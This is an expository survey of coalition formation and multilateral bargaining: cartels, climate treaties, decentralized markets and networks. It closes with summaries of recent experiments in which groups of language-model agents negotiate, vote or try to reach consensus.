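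Suppose several firms make the same product at the same constant unit cost, and the price falls linearly as total output rises. Firms in a group choose their output jointly and share the profit, while separate groups compete. With m groups in the market, each group earns 1/(m + 1)² in suitable units, regardless of its size, so a group of four firms earns no more in total than a rival firm on its own. A single cartel earns 1/4, two groups earn 1/9 each, and three earn 1/16 each.

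With three firms, a full cartel gives each firm 1/12. A firm that left would earn 1/9 if the other two stayed together, but Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, show that the two would split up, because each would earn 1/16 apart and only 1/18 together. The firm that left would then also earn 1/16, so all three stay. Four firms also stay together, because each earns 1/16 in the cartel and would earn only 1/25 if the cartel collapsed.

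The general case needs one comparison. Suppose K firms have left to act alone and m remain. Each of the m firms gets 1/(m(K + 2)²) if they stay together and 1/(K + m + 1)² if they all separate. Staying together is at least as good when

m ≥ (K + 1)².

If one of five firms leaves the cartel, the remaining four are just enough to sustain it, since each earns 1/36 whether they stay together or separate. If they stay together, the fifth firm earns 1/9, four times as much as each member. It therefore stays out, since it would earn only 1/20 in a full cartel.

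Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, analysed this cartel assuming that whoever refuses an offer proposes next, each group is final once it forms, members share profits equally, and delay costs nothing. With five firms, if one leaves the cartel, the other four earn the same whether they stay together or separate. The cartel therefore has four members if indifferent firms stay together, and five if they separate, because then no firm gains by leaving. With six firms there is no such tie, and the cartel has five members.

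In Ray and Vohra's model, firms also negotiate their shares, and delay slightly reduces the value of an agreement. The firm that proposes the four-member cartel therefore gets slightly more than a quarter of the cartel's profit, which breaks the tie. The only equilibrium outcome is then a cartel of four firms with one firm outside. The negotiated shares approach equality as the firms become more patient.

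More firms stay out of the cartel when the industry is larger. Ray and Vohra's formula gives two outsiders in an industry of 11 firms and eight in an industry of 100. Only the firms lose when some of them stay out. With five firms, total profit falls from 1/4 to 2/9, but customers pay a lower price.

### What a departing firm expects

Whether a full cartel can last depends heavily on the assumed reaction to a departure:

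| What a departing firm expects | Industries in which the full cartel lasts |
|---|---|
| The others flood the market and drive its profit to zero | Any number of firms |
| The others stay together | Two firms |
| The others all separate | Any number of firms |
| The others form the groups that suit them, and each group is final | Two to four firms |
| Groups can break up further but never merge | Two, three, four or nine firms, among industries of up to nine |

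The assumption in the top row is a traditional way to turn a situation with external effects into a characteristic function. Ray and Vohra object that the remaining firms would have to ruin their own profits to carry out the threat.

The bottom row comes from *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997). All the parties start in one coalition, and any group may leave. Coalitions can split again, but parties who have separated can't reunite. A group leaves only if it gains from an arrangement that would itself survive further departures. The analysis works backward from the case where all parties are separate, and no further split is possible, to larger coalitions.

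With five firms, this approach also rules out the full cartel, but it predicts two pairs and a single firm instead of a group of four and an outsider. The group of four can't last because two of its members could leave as a pair and get 1/32 each instead of 1/36. The two pairs last because if one split, the other would split too, and each firm would get 1/36.

In the 1999 model, by contrast, a pair that has formed can't split. Suppose one firm is alone and two others have formed a pair. The remaining two firms each get 1/25 by staying apart and 1/32 by pairing, and they needn't worry that the first pair will break up. The two models predict different replacements for the full cartel because they treat different commitments as permanent.

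With nine firms, the full cartel is stable and gives each firm 1/36. A firm that left would earn 1/9 if the other eight stayed together, but they would not. Besides the full cartel and complete separation, only three arrangements are stable: groups of five and four, three groups of three, and three pairs with three single firms. The most any firm earns in these three is 1/36, in the group of four, so no firm gains by leaving the cartel. A large coalition can thus survive because the medium-sized ones that might replace it are unstable.

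External effects can also hurt outsiders. Another of Ray and Vohra's examples could describe three countries considering an alliance. All three together earn 60. If two form an alliance, they earn 41 and the third gets 5. If all stay separate, each gets 15. An equal division of the 60 fails because two countries could form a pair and get 20.5 each instead of 20. But a division of 5.5, 27 and 27.5 can last. In a pair, each partner must get at least 15 or it would leave, so neither can get more than 26. The two countries with the larger shares therefore have no reason to form a smaller alliance. The third accepts 5.5, although it would get 15 if nobody cooperated, because if it left, the other two would stay allied and it would get only 5.

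Cooperative theory also needs an assumption about how the remaining parties react when a coalition forms. The recursive core, one version of the core, assumes they do whatever they would agree on among themselves. Kóczy (2006), in *Sequential Coalition Formation and the Core in the Presence of Externalities*, modifies Bloch's game and shows that the equilibria that don't depend on the order of moves match the pessimistic form of the recursive core.

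### Can renegotiation recover the losses?

In the five-firm example, the cartel and the outsider each earn 1/9, but all five firms together could earn 1/4. If the two sides renegotiate and split the extra 1/36 equally, the outsider gets 1/8 and each cartel member gets 1/32. Everyone gains, though the outsider still gets four times as much as a member.

Ray and Vohra explain why they do not simply add this step to their model. The outsider can demand a good offer only because it has left. Once it returns, another member may have a reason to leave and demand the same treatment. Determining whether bargaining ends at the efficient agreement therefore requires a model of these moves over time.

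*A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions* (Gomes, 1999) models groups that can keep negotiating after they form. With three parties, there is a single stationary outcome, which is efficient. *Multilateral contracting with externalities* (Gomes, 2005) shows that if a coalition of everyone is efficient, it forms after a finite number of rounds, and any losses disappear as the parties become more patient. If a coalition of everyone is not efficient, perhaps because such a large group would be hard to manage, bargaining can stall. When coalitions benefit outsiders, there may be delays, and some of the loss can remain however patient the parties are.

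Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, assume that an agreement lasts until all its signatories consent to change it. The parties receive payoffs while they negotiate, so an early agreement can matter even if a later one replaces it. Without external effects, bargaining always reaches an efficient outcome, even if strategies depend on history. With external effects, it still does so if there are three parties, because each has enough power to block changes. But in some four-party games, every equilibrium in which the parties respond only to the current situation is inefficient. A signatory can veto changes to its own agreement, but not agreements among others that reduce its payoff.

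Temporary agreements make efficiency harder to sustain. *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions* (Gomes and Jehiel, 2005) studies parties who can repeatedly move from one arrangement to another. Some of them may be able to leave an efficient arrangement in a way that hurts the rest. For example, a factory owner who is free to start polluting again next year can ask the neighbours for a new payment every year. The others may then prefer a less efficient arrangement that exposes them less to such demands, so inefficiency can persist even among patient parties.

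Efficiency also depends on whether others' actions affect the payoff a party gets by leaving the talks for good. Bloch and Gomes, in *Contracting with externalities and outside options*, find that if they don't affect it, bargaining is efficient unless the parties fail to coordinate. If they do, every equilibrium may be inefficient. Climate negotiations are an example of the second case, since a country that stays out still benefits from other countries' emission cuts.

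Heitzig (2011), in *Efficiency in face of externalities when binding hierarchical agreements are possible*, shows that letting coalitions sign agreements with one another as units can restore efficiency in the cartel example and in a public-good problem relevant to environmental treaties. In the five-firm example, the cartel would keep its own contract and sign another with the outsider.

### Climate treaties

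A simple model shows why a treaty might attract few members. Suppose there are ten countries, and each unit of emissions that any of them cuts is worth 1 to every country. A country that cuts q units pays q²/2. Acting alone, it cuts 1 unit, because it counts only its own benefit. A treaty's k members count one another's benefits, so each cuts k units. The payoffs are:

- member: 10 − k + k²/2
- outsider: 10 − k + k² − 1/2

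Each member of a four-country treaty gets 14, but a member that leaves while the other three stay gets 15.5. A member of a three-country treaty gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so the largest treaty that can last has three members. Adding more countries doesn't change this limit, because it raises the payoffs from staying and leaving by the same amount.

This is the usual form of the pessimistic result, associated with Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994). Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments between countries could enlarge a treaty, but only if some countries committed to cooperating. In Barrett's version, a treaty can be large, but mainly when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries acting separately.

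The result changes if a country that leaves expects others to follow. In a treaty with five members, each gets 17.5. If one leaves, a treaty of the remaining four wouldn't last, so membership shrinks to three and the country that left first gets only 15.5. A five-member treaty can therefore last. By the same reasoning, among treaties with six to ten members, only one with eight can last.

| What a departing country expects | Largest lasting treaty | Each member | Each outsider | Share of the possible gain |
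|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other members stay | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 12% |
| Others leave whenever they would gain | 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 76% |
| The treaty collapses | 10 | 50 | – | 100% |

Without a treaty, each country gets 9.5. The bottom row follows Chander and Tulkens, who assume that the remaining countries all separate. The middle row follows the farsighted approach that Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis and others have applied to treaties. The farsighted approach doesn't guarantee full cooperation. In the public-good example in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, everyone cooperates only if the number of parties is a power of two. With seven parties, four pay for the good and three benefit for free.

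The farsighted result requires countries to trust a long chain of predictions and leaves them to settle who stays outside. In the ten-country example, an outsider gets almost twice as much as a member, so each country would like to be one of the two that don't join. If they all wait for others to commit, like owners holding out to be the last to sell, the treaty may start late or not at all.

Real treaties don't fit a general limit of three members. Ronald Mitchell's database lists 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements between 1800 and 2018, including amendments and protocols, and some have very wide membership. Wide membership is still consistent with Barrett's result if the treaty changes behaviour very little. This is possible under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which almost every country joined, because it lets each one set its own target and imposes no penalty for missing it.

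The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for richer countries, but the United States signed and never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2012. Both decisions fit the incentive to stay out, although the treaty did not collapse after either one. When the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, no other country followed before it rejoined in 2021. This is evidence against the chain of departures in the farsighted models, but it is weak because a country gains little by leaving a treaty that demands little.

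The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required large cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out and later added a fund to help poorer members. Both measures reduce the gain from leaving. In the ten-country example, a country that left a full treaty would get 81.5 instead of 50 if the others stayed, so a penalty above 31.5 would keep it in. Montreal was an easier case than climate change, since substitutes for the chemicals were available fairly cheaply and the United States expected to benefit even from acting alone. Its success therefore doesn't show that trade penalties of a similar size would hold a demanding climate treaty together.

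## Bargaining in large markets

A budget or a treaty binds many parties at once, but a sale needs only a buyer and a seller, and either can leave to deal with somebody else. Economists usually predict prices in markets with many buyers and sellers without modelling bargaining. They look for the competitive (or Walrasian) price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. Suppose 60 buyers each value a good at 1, and 40 sellers each have one unit that is worth nothing to them. The competitive price is 1, because at any lower price all 60 buyers want a unit and the 20 who would miss out have a reason to offer more. Traders who bargain in pairs may not arrive at the same price, even if they lose almost nothing by waiting.

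### One seller and several buyers

In the smallest case, one seller has a single unit and two buyers value it differently. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, let the seller choose a buyer in each round, after which a coin toss decides which of the two names a price. With stationary strategies and very patient players, the price approaches half of the higher valuation or the whole of the lower one, whichever is larger. If the first buyer values the unit at 100, the second buyer has this effect:

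| Second buyer's valuation | Price |
|---|---|
| No second buyer | 50 |
| 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 |

A second buyer with a valuation of 40 makes no difference, because the seller already gets 50 and has no reason to sell for 40. If the second buyer's valuation is 60, the first buyer has to pay nearly 60, even though the seller almost always trades with the first buyer. This is because the second buyer expects to gain almost nothing and so would pay nearly 60. Adding a third buyer with a valuation of 55 would change nothing.

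If both buyers value the unit at 100, the seller gets almost the full 100. This is the same game as the committee in which V has a veto and needs one more vote, where V's share also approached 100. But if the sale needed both buyers' consent, perhaps because they would own the good jointly, the seller's stationary share would fall from a half with one buyer to a third with two. Adding a buyer therefore helps the seller if either buyer can complete the deal alone, but hurts if the new buyer can block it.

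The core allows a wider range of prices. When the buyers value the good at 100 and 60, the core runs from 60 to 100, because at any price below 60 the seller and the second buyer could do better by trading with each other. Bargaining leads to a price of 60, the bottom of that range. When the valuations are 100 and 40, the core runs from 40 to 100 and bargaining leads to a price of 50. The Shapley value gives the second buyer 10 units in the first case, although that buyer hardly ever trades.

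When the seller has several units, the order of sales also matters because each sale changes the competition for the next, as Abreu and Manea (2024) show in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*. Suppose there are two units and three buyers with valuations of 40, 30 and 10. Without the third buyer, the seller would get half of each remaining valuation, or 35 in total. With the third buyer, the seller gets 40. The seller can sell to the third buyer for 10 and then charge the first 30, because the second is still waiting. The seller can also sell to the second for 20 and then to the first for 20. Since both sequences earn the seller the same amount, there are equilibria in which the third buyer gets a unit a quarter of the time instead of the second, who values it three times as much.

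A seller with enough units for everyone can gain by holding one back. Three buyers who each value a unit at 100 would pay 50 each, or 150 in total. If the seller commits to selling only two units, without saying to whom, the buyers compete and pay about 200 in total. Abreu and Manea prove that leaving out more than one buyer never helps. In this example, selling only one unit would reduce the seller's income to 100.

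All these prices depend on stationary strategies. In the game with one unit, history-dependent strategies can support any price from 50 to 100, whatever the second buyer's valuation. The price can fall below a competing bid of 60 if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a refusal, since the buyers then barely compete. It can rise above 60 if the first buyer expects that, after a refusal, the seller will spend several rounds in fruitless talks with the second. Abreu and Manea recover the prices in the table by requiring that a failed negotiation with a buyer not greatly raise that buyer's relative chance of trading, and that the seller not approach a buyer hoping the talks will fail.

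### A market with a constant population

*Equilibrium in a Market with Sequential Bargaining* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1985) models a market where many buyers and sellers meet at random. When a pair trades and leaves, an identical buyer and seller replace them, so there are always B buyers and S sellers. As the loss from delay approaches zero, the price approaches B/(B + S). With 60 buyers and 40 sellers, this limit is 0.6 instead of 1.

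A simplified version, in which a pair separates after a refusal, shows where the 0.6 comes from. Suppose 20 pairs form in each round, so a seller meets a buyer with probability 1/2 and a buyer meets a seller with probability 1/3. Let Vₛ and V_b be what a seller and a buyer expect at the start of a round. By agreeing now instead of waiting, a pair gains

G = 1 − δ(Vₛ + V_b).

The proposer keeps all of G, and each side proposes half the time. Therefore

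(1 − δ)Vₛ = ½ × G/2 and (1 − δ)V_b = ⅓ × G/2.

A seller expects 1.5 times as much as a buyer, because sellers find partners 1.5 times as often. As δ approaches 1, the two payoffs add up to 1, so the seller gets 0.6 and the buyer 0.4.

A single seller facing two identical buyers could take the whole surplus, because the losing buyer would get nothing. But in this market, a buyer who loses a sale will soon meet another seller and face no more competition than before. A patient buyer therefore has little reason to outbid a rival.

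### Stocks and flows

Douglas Gale replied in 1987 that supply and demand should be measured by the people entering the market, not by those already in it. In Rubinstein and Wolinsky's model, one new buyer and one new seller enter after every deal. Supply from entrants therefore equals their demand at any price between 0 and 1, so 0.6 is a competitive price after all. Gale also argued that a model shouldn't fix the number of people waiting in advance, because that number usually depends on how quickly they trade.

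Lauermann (2011), in *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining Games*, adds an accounting argument. At a price of 0.6, the 60 buyers expect to gain 24 in total, and the 40 sellers expect to gain another 24. But the 40 units these 100 people have to trade are worth only 40. They can expect 48 only because newcomers will keep arriving, so 0.6 can't be the competitive price for the original 100 alone.

The price does approach 1 if buyers outnumber sellers among the entrants. Suppose 60 buyers and 40 sellers enter in every round, and a small share of those who fail to trade give up and leave. In a simple case of Lauermann's model, every seller meets a buyer in each round and both are equally likely to propose. The unsuccessful buyers accumulate, with these results:

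| Share of unsuccessful traders who leave each round | Buyers in the market | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 2,040 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 20,040 | 0.997 |

Binmore and Herrero showed in 1988 that the price also approaches 1 if no new traders enter. Each deal removes one buyer and one seller, so a market of 60 buyers and 40 sellers shrinks to 30 and 10, and eventually to 21 and 1. Buyers know that a patient seller can wait until only one seller is left for 21 buyers.

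Gale's theorems are much more general than these examples. The 1987 paper allows many valuations and costs. In papers from 1986, people trade several divisible goods, can make any number of exchanges before leaving and don't mind waiting. Everyone still ends up with the goods they would have chosen at competitive prices. This is roughly because, if some pairs were exchanging two apples for an orange and others one apple for an orange, a patient trader could wait for the better rate.

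The dispute is therefore mostly about which numbers define the market. Gale's choice seems more useful, because we can learn little about scarcity from the number of people waiting unless we also know who will replace them.

### When the price fails to become competitive

Cheap delay isn't enough by itself. Lauermann identifies four conditions that the outcome must satisfy as delay becomes cheap:

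- Buyers with higher valuations and sellers with lower costs are more likely to trade.
- A buyer who values the good more than someone who is certain to trade keeps the whole difference, and likewise for a seller with lower costs.
- Traders who aren't certain to trade are easy to find.
- Any two such traders already expect, between them, at least what they could gain from each other.

The second condition can fail when one side makes all the offers. In a scaled-up version of one of Lauermann's examples, 200 sellers enter each round, along with 100 buyers who value the good at 1 and 100 who value it at 0.1. The competitive price is at most 0.1, and everyone could trade at that price. But suppose the sellers make every offer and know each buyer's valuation. They all demand 1, and buyers who value the good at 1 accept because the next seller would demand the same. Half the sellers eventually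 trade, so each can expect about 0.5 and none will sell for 0.1.

When buyers' valuations vary continuously, the price becomes competitive if buyers make some of the offers or if sellers can't observe valuations. Either way, a buyer with a high valuation can act like one with a lower valuation. Private information made unanimous agreement harder in large groups, but here it prevents sellers from charging each buyer their full valuation.

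Search costs can have a similar effect to one-sided offers. Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that even small search costs can keep prices far from competitive. Suppose sellers set all the prices and each visit to a seller costs a buyer 0.01. If every seller charges 0.5, any of them can raise the price by almost 0.01 without losing the buyer who has just arrived. The same is true at every price below 1, so the price rises to 1. Buyers who foresee this won't pay for even the first visit. More generally, when traders choose whether to enter, there can be an equilibrium in which nobody enters because nobody else does. Gale's convergence result for markets with entry excludes cases in which trade disappears in this way.

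Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1990) found that a small number of traders who observe and remember one another's behaviour can sustain prices that aren't competitive, because anyone who undercuts the agreed price may suffer for it later. The possible prices still depend on how traders meet. With one seller and two buyers who both value the good at 100, any price from 50 to 100 is possible if the seller chooses whom to approach, but only 100 is possible if they meet at random. McLennan and Sonnenschein (1991), in *Sequential Bargaining as a Noncooperative Foundation for Walrasian Equilibrium*, generalised Gale's theorem and showed that it depends on traders not observing their partners' past behaviour.

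A committee can punish a greedy proposer more easily when it has more members, but greedy traders are harder to punish in a large anonymous market. Two traders will almost never meet again, and nobody else knows what happened between them.

Bargaining can lead to competitive prices even in a small market. In Dávila and Eeckhout (2008), *Competitive bargaining equilibrium*, two people exchange goods by taking turns offering a price and a maximum quantity. Whoever accepts an offer chooses how much to trade, up to that maximum. As the two become more patient, the stationary outcome approaches a competitive one. If they can offer only prices, there are generally also equilibria that waste some of the gains from trade, however patient they are.

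### Limited partners and outside options

In the models so far, any buyer could meet any seller. *Bargaining in Stationary Networks* (Manea, 2011) limits trade to linked pairs, perhaps connected by location or acquaintance. Each deal is worth 1, and newcomers take the network positions of those who trade.

Suppose seller 1 can trade with buyers A, B and C, while seller 2 can trade only with B and C. When everyone is patient, every trade takes place at a price of 0.6, which matches Rubinstein and Wolinsky's formula for three buyers and two sellers. If seller 2 can no longer trade with B, the market splits, with seller 1 selling to A and B at 0.67 and seller 2 selling to C at 0.5. Seller 1 and C still meet but no longer trade, because seller 1 expects 0.67 from its other partners and C expects 0.5 from seller 2, which together exceed the 1 they have to divide.

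The procedure for finding these prices starts with the group of buyers that has the fewest sellers per buyer, counting every seller that any of them can reach. If that ratio is r, each buyer in the group gets r/(1 + r) and the sellers get the rest. The procedure then removes the group and its sellers and repeats. After the lost link, A and B have one seller between them, so r is 1/2 and each gets 1/3. That leaves C and seller 2, who split the value equally.

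The number of links is a poor guide to bargaining power. Suppose four sellers each have two buyers who can trade with nobody else, and a ninth buyer can trade with all four sellers. By Manea's method, the ninth buyer gets 0.31, the same as each buyer with a single link, because every seller can always turn to its own two buyers instead.

These payoffs are the same in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, but only because newcomers replace the players who leave, which keeps the network unchanged. Abreu and Manea (2012), in *Markov Equilibria in a Model of Bargaining in Networks*, find that without replacement even stationary payoffs may not be unique, and that in some networks every stationary equilibrium wastes some of the gains from trade, however patient the players are. *Decentralized bargaining in matching markets* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for markets where departures change the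 remaining traders' bargaining positions.

Outside options also allow a change in one match to affect payoffs in others. *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs 2019) gives an example with chefs, less skilled cooks, maîtres (high-end restaurant managers) and ordinary managers. A chef and a maître can earn 100 together, a chef and an ordinary manager 80, a cook and a maître 60, and a cook and an ordinary manager 50. New people of every type keep arriving, and proposers choose whom to approach. When waiting carries little risk, the chef and the maître get 50 each. An ordinary manager who wants a chef must match the chef's 50, which leaves the manager 30. A cook who wants an ordinary manager must match that 30, which leaves the cook 20.

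If a chef and a maître could earn 106 together, they would get 53 each. The manager would get only 27 and the cook would get 23, although neither is part of the match that improved. But if a cook and a manager could earn 52 instead of 50, the cook would get the extra 2 and nobody else's payoff would change. Small changes spread only from matches that set other people's outside options to matches that depend on those options.

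This affects who will invest in skills. If the chef paid for the training that produces the extra 6, the maître still gets half of it, so the chef may not train even when the benefits exceed the cost. If maîtres had to compete for the trained chef, the chef could keep the full 6. *Bargaining Foundations for Price Taking in Matching Markets* (Elliott and Talamàs, 2025) shows that as players become patient, a minimal amount of competition is enough to prevent anyone's investment from changing a partner's payoff, if that competition is always present. A steady flow of new entrants doesn't guarantee it, even if everyone is very patient.

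## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to run multilateral negotiations with AI agents instead of students. Each agent runs on a large language model, which generates text that can serve as offers or votes. The agent's instructions set its goals, but it doesn't always pursue them competently.

Only some of these experiments study bargaining in the sense of the earlier models. In others, the agents share a budget without voting on it, or have to agree on a number when none of them prefers one number over another. The difference affects how to interpret a group's failure, since its members may be holding out for more, or they may all be willing to agree and still never settle on anything.

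### Three agents voting on a plan

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Fuad Ali, 2026) reports the experiments closest to Baron and Ferejohn's closed rule. Three agents each represent a group and are told to get the best payoff for it. One agent proposes a plan from a fixed menu, all three vote, and each group gets a fallback payoff if the vote fails. This is like the last round of a closed-rule game, except that the proposer can't divide the payoffs freely.

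The first agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one of the eight plans would leave all three groups better off than the fallback. Each game produced two final offers under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each of those 15 left at least one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, two passed, both of which left all three groups better off.

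The majority results roughly match the theory, but the unanimity results don't, because every menu included a compromise that all three agents should have accepted. Under unanimity, the other two agents never suggested it in 24 counteroffers, and the proposers put it to a final vote only twice. Ali then replayed the 12 unanimity games up to the final offer, without holding a vote. With the usual instructions, one proposer chose the compromise. Nine did when Ali also showed them how many groups would gain from each plan, repeated the number of votes needed, and told them to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses.

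To test the effect on actual agreements, Ali used Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in a simpler game with four plans and unanimity. One menu looked like this:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested compromise | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Proposer's favourite | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
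| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

Before the proposer made an offer, the party that would lose from the proposer's favourite plan could request a different one. In this game, that party requested the first plan, but the proposer offered the third. That party voted no, so everyone got the fallback. A proposer who thought about the vote would have offered the second plan and received 57 instead of 41.

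In all 60 games of the final experiment, the requesting party asked for a plan that would help everyone. Two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that three yes votes were necessary, but only one copy was also given the number of groups that would gain from each plan. Agreement rose from 6 of 60 games without these counts to 31 of 60 with them, an increase of 42 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5).

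The voters made no comparable mistakes. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have hurt it. The proposers seem to have chosen the plan they liked best without working out how the others would vote, even though they could see the payoffs they needed to do so. Selfishness alone does not explain this, because a failed offer earns the proposer less than either compromise.

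Two of the four plans were compromises, so a random choice would pick a compromise half the time. Even with the counts, the proposers did little better than that. In 17 of the 31 successful games, they chose the compromise that gave them less. They may simply have learned to pick any plan marked with a three.

Students in the laboratory legislatures tended to make the opposite errors, with proposers claiming too little and voters demanding too much. But the AI voters' perfect record is partly a result of the design, because they saw an explicit comparison of their offer with the fallback and Ali had screened the model on this kind of vote.

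Each experiment had three parties, all played by the same model. They chose from a short menu with known payoffs and had only one final offer. Both models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do as well without the help.

### Holding out against a saboteur

Repeated offers let agents correct a bad proposal, but also give them a reason to wait for a better one. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate the terms of a project, such as its budget and location. Each agent had a private score for every option and a minimum total below which it would do better without a deal. The agents took turns proposing for up to 15 rounds, and a deal needed four of the five votes.

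One of the five agents secretly wanted the talks to fail. The other four could always pass a deal that satisfied them all without the saboteur's vote. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, requiring all but one party to agree ends delay, but here the saboteur uses up the one refusal allowed, so each of the others has a veto again.

The table shows how often the groups agreed in the main version of the game. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem in writing before it answers. The last column leaves out agreements in which a party accepted less than its minimum.

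| Model | Games with a deal | Deals below some party's minimum | Games with a valid deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% |

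A high agreement rate can be a sign of poor bargaining. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in almost every game, but in two thirds of them some party would have done better by walking away.

The reasoning versions of Gemini and Grok had the opposite problem. Two of the four honest agents were told to bargain hard, and those two rejected 72% (Gemini) and 81% (Grok) of the proposals that met their own minimum. When an honest agent made a proposal that would have satisfied all four, it passed only about one time in ten. Groups that reached agreement took 12 or 13 rounds on average.

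Many of the refusals were strategic. A deal in round 14 was worth as much as one in round 1, so an agent lost nothing by rejecting an early offer unless the group ran out of time. One agent rejected a deal worth 77 points to it because it hoped for 92. Other refusals were mistakes. Some agents voted no because they expected the saboteur to block the deal, which its vote alone couldn't do.

Sarker and colleagues also let the agents rate one another after each of 20 games. By the fifth game, the saboteur had the lowest rating in at least 82% of the assessments. The ratings alone did not significantly increase agreement, but they helped when the instructions also explained how to use them in proposals and votes. In scenarios with only one hard bargainer, Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5% without ratings to as much as 68.5%. The same instructions did not help when every party had the same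 fixed rating, so the agents needed both informative ratings and the instructions. Gemini benefited less, although its ratings were more accurate.

### A simulated coalition agreement

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) examines who gets the most from a deal. It simulates the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, using copies of Google's Gemma 3 model trained on the manifestos of the three parties that eventually governed together. A copy trained on the largest party's manifesto also acted as formateur and drafted the agreement over four rounds.

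They then traced the agreement's clauses back to the manifestos. A party earned three points for a clause that remained unchanged, two for one weakened during the talks, and one for a clause that combined several parties' ideas.

| Party | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA (formateur) | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 22.9% | 28.2% |

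The two smaller parties did better than expected from their number of seats, as small parties do in real cabinets. But this is weak evidence about bargaining power. In the real parliament, no two of these parties had a majority, so each could have brought the coalition down by leaving. The simulated parties couldn't leave, and they never voted on the result. The score also gives a clause on animal welfare the same weight as one on education.

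The design also influenced the result. Van Mulders and colleagues gave the formateur every party's Banzhaf index, but in early tests a formateur without party training still favoured the moderate parties. About 54% of the simulated measures had no counterpart in the agreement the parties actually signed.

### What happens in larger groups

Groups of seven students failed more often than groups of three. Most AI experiments with larger groups use simpler tasks than dividing money, which makes it easier to tell whether conflict causes the failures.

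In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. The group has to settle on one of these numbers, and the agents have no preference among them. Every agent sees all the others' proposals. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Without saboteurs, groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 only 33.3%.

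The failures were failures of coordination, because no agent had anything to gain by holding out. Most of the unsuccessful groups ran out of time. They would have finished in one round if every agent had adopted the lowest number proposed, but the agents shared no such rule and didn't reliably find one. The agents ran on two small models, and the larger succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 16% for the smaller. Just mentioning that saboteurs might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75% to 59%.

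A similar experiment suggests that a simple filter can help such groups agree. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested groups of 15 agents running on an even smaller model. In one set of ten trials without a saboteur, the groups agreed six times. When a filter removed the six highest and six lowest numbers before the agents saw them, the groups agreed all ten times.

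Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, studied consensus among AI agents with a mild conflict of interest. In their game, 36 agents must all choose the same colour within 50 rounds. Half of them earn £0.20 if the group settles on red and £0.15 if it settles on blue, and the other half earn the reverse. If they never agree, they get nothing. Each agent sees only the choices of its neighbours in a network.

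Six older open models succeeded in only 165 of 2,160 games (8%), while the much newer ChatGPT 5.6-sol succeeded in 129 of 180 (72%). Human groups in comparable experiments have succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the set-up.

Some of the older models' failures look like holding out. In one set of 30 games, Qwen 2.5 72B never moved from its preferred colour. This is a poor strategy when an agent risks £0.15 to gain an extra £0.05, and it may reflect a misunderstanding of the game more than a plan to win it.

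ChatGPT's agents were much more willing to follow their neighbours, but this could cause a different kind of deadlock. In a network of nine tight clusters of four, they failed in all 30 games when they couldn't send messages. An agent in a red cluster sees mostly red and has no reason to change, even if the next cluster is blue. When the agents could message their neighbours, they told one another about more distant clusters and succeeded in 18 of 30 games.

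Jones and colleagues also ran some of the games with 20 agents, still requiring unanimity. The table combines the six older models' results in the same type of network, with 180 games in each cell.

| Who can receive messages | Successes with 20 agents | Successes with 36 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 29 | 63 |
| Neighbours only | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | 7 | 1 |

When agents could message everyone, the larger groups did better, the opposite of what Berdoz and colleagues found. The improvement came from three models, while the other three never succeeded at either size. So adding agents doesn't always make agreement harder, even when all of them must agree. Neither study settles how group size affects bargaining over money. Testing that would require current models to divide a fixed sum under the same quota while only the number of parties changed.

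### When nobody takes charge

In many practical settings, agents don't vote. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with clear inputs and outputs. They have more trouble dealing with one another as peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

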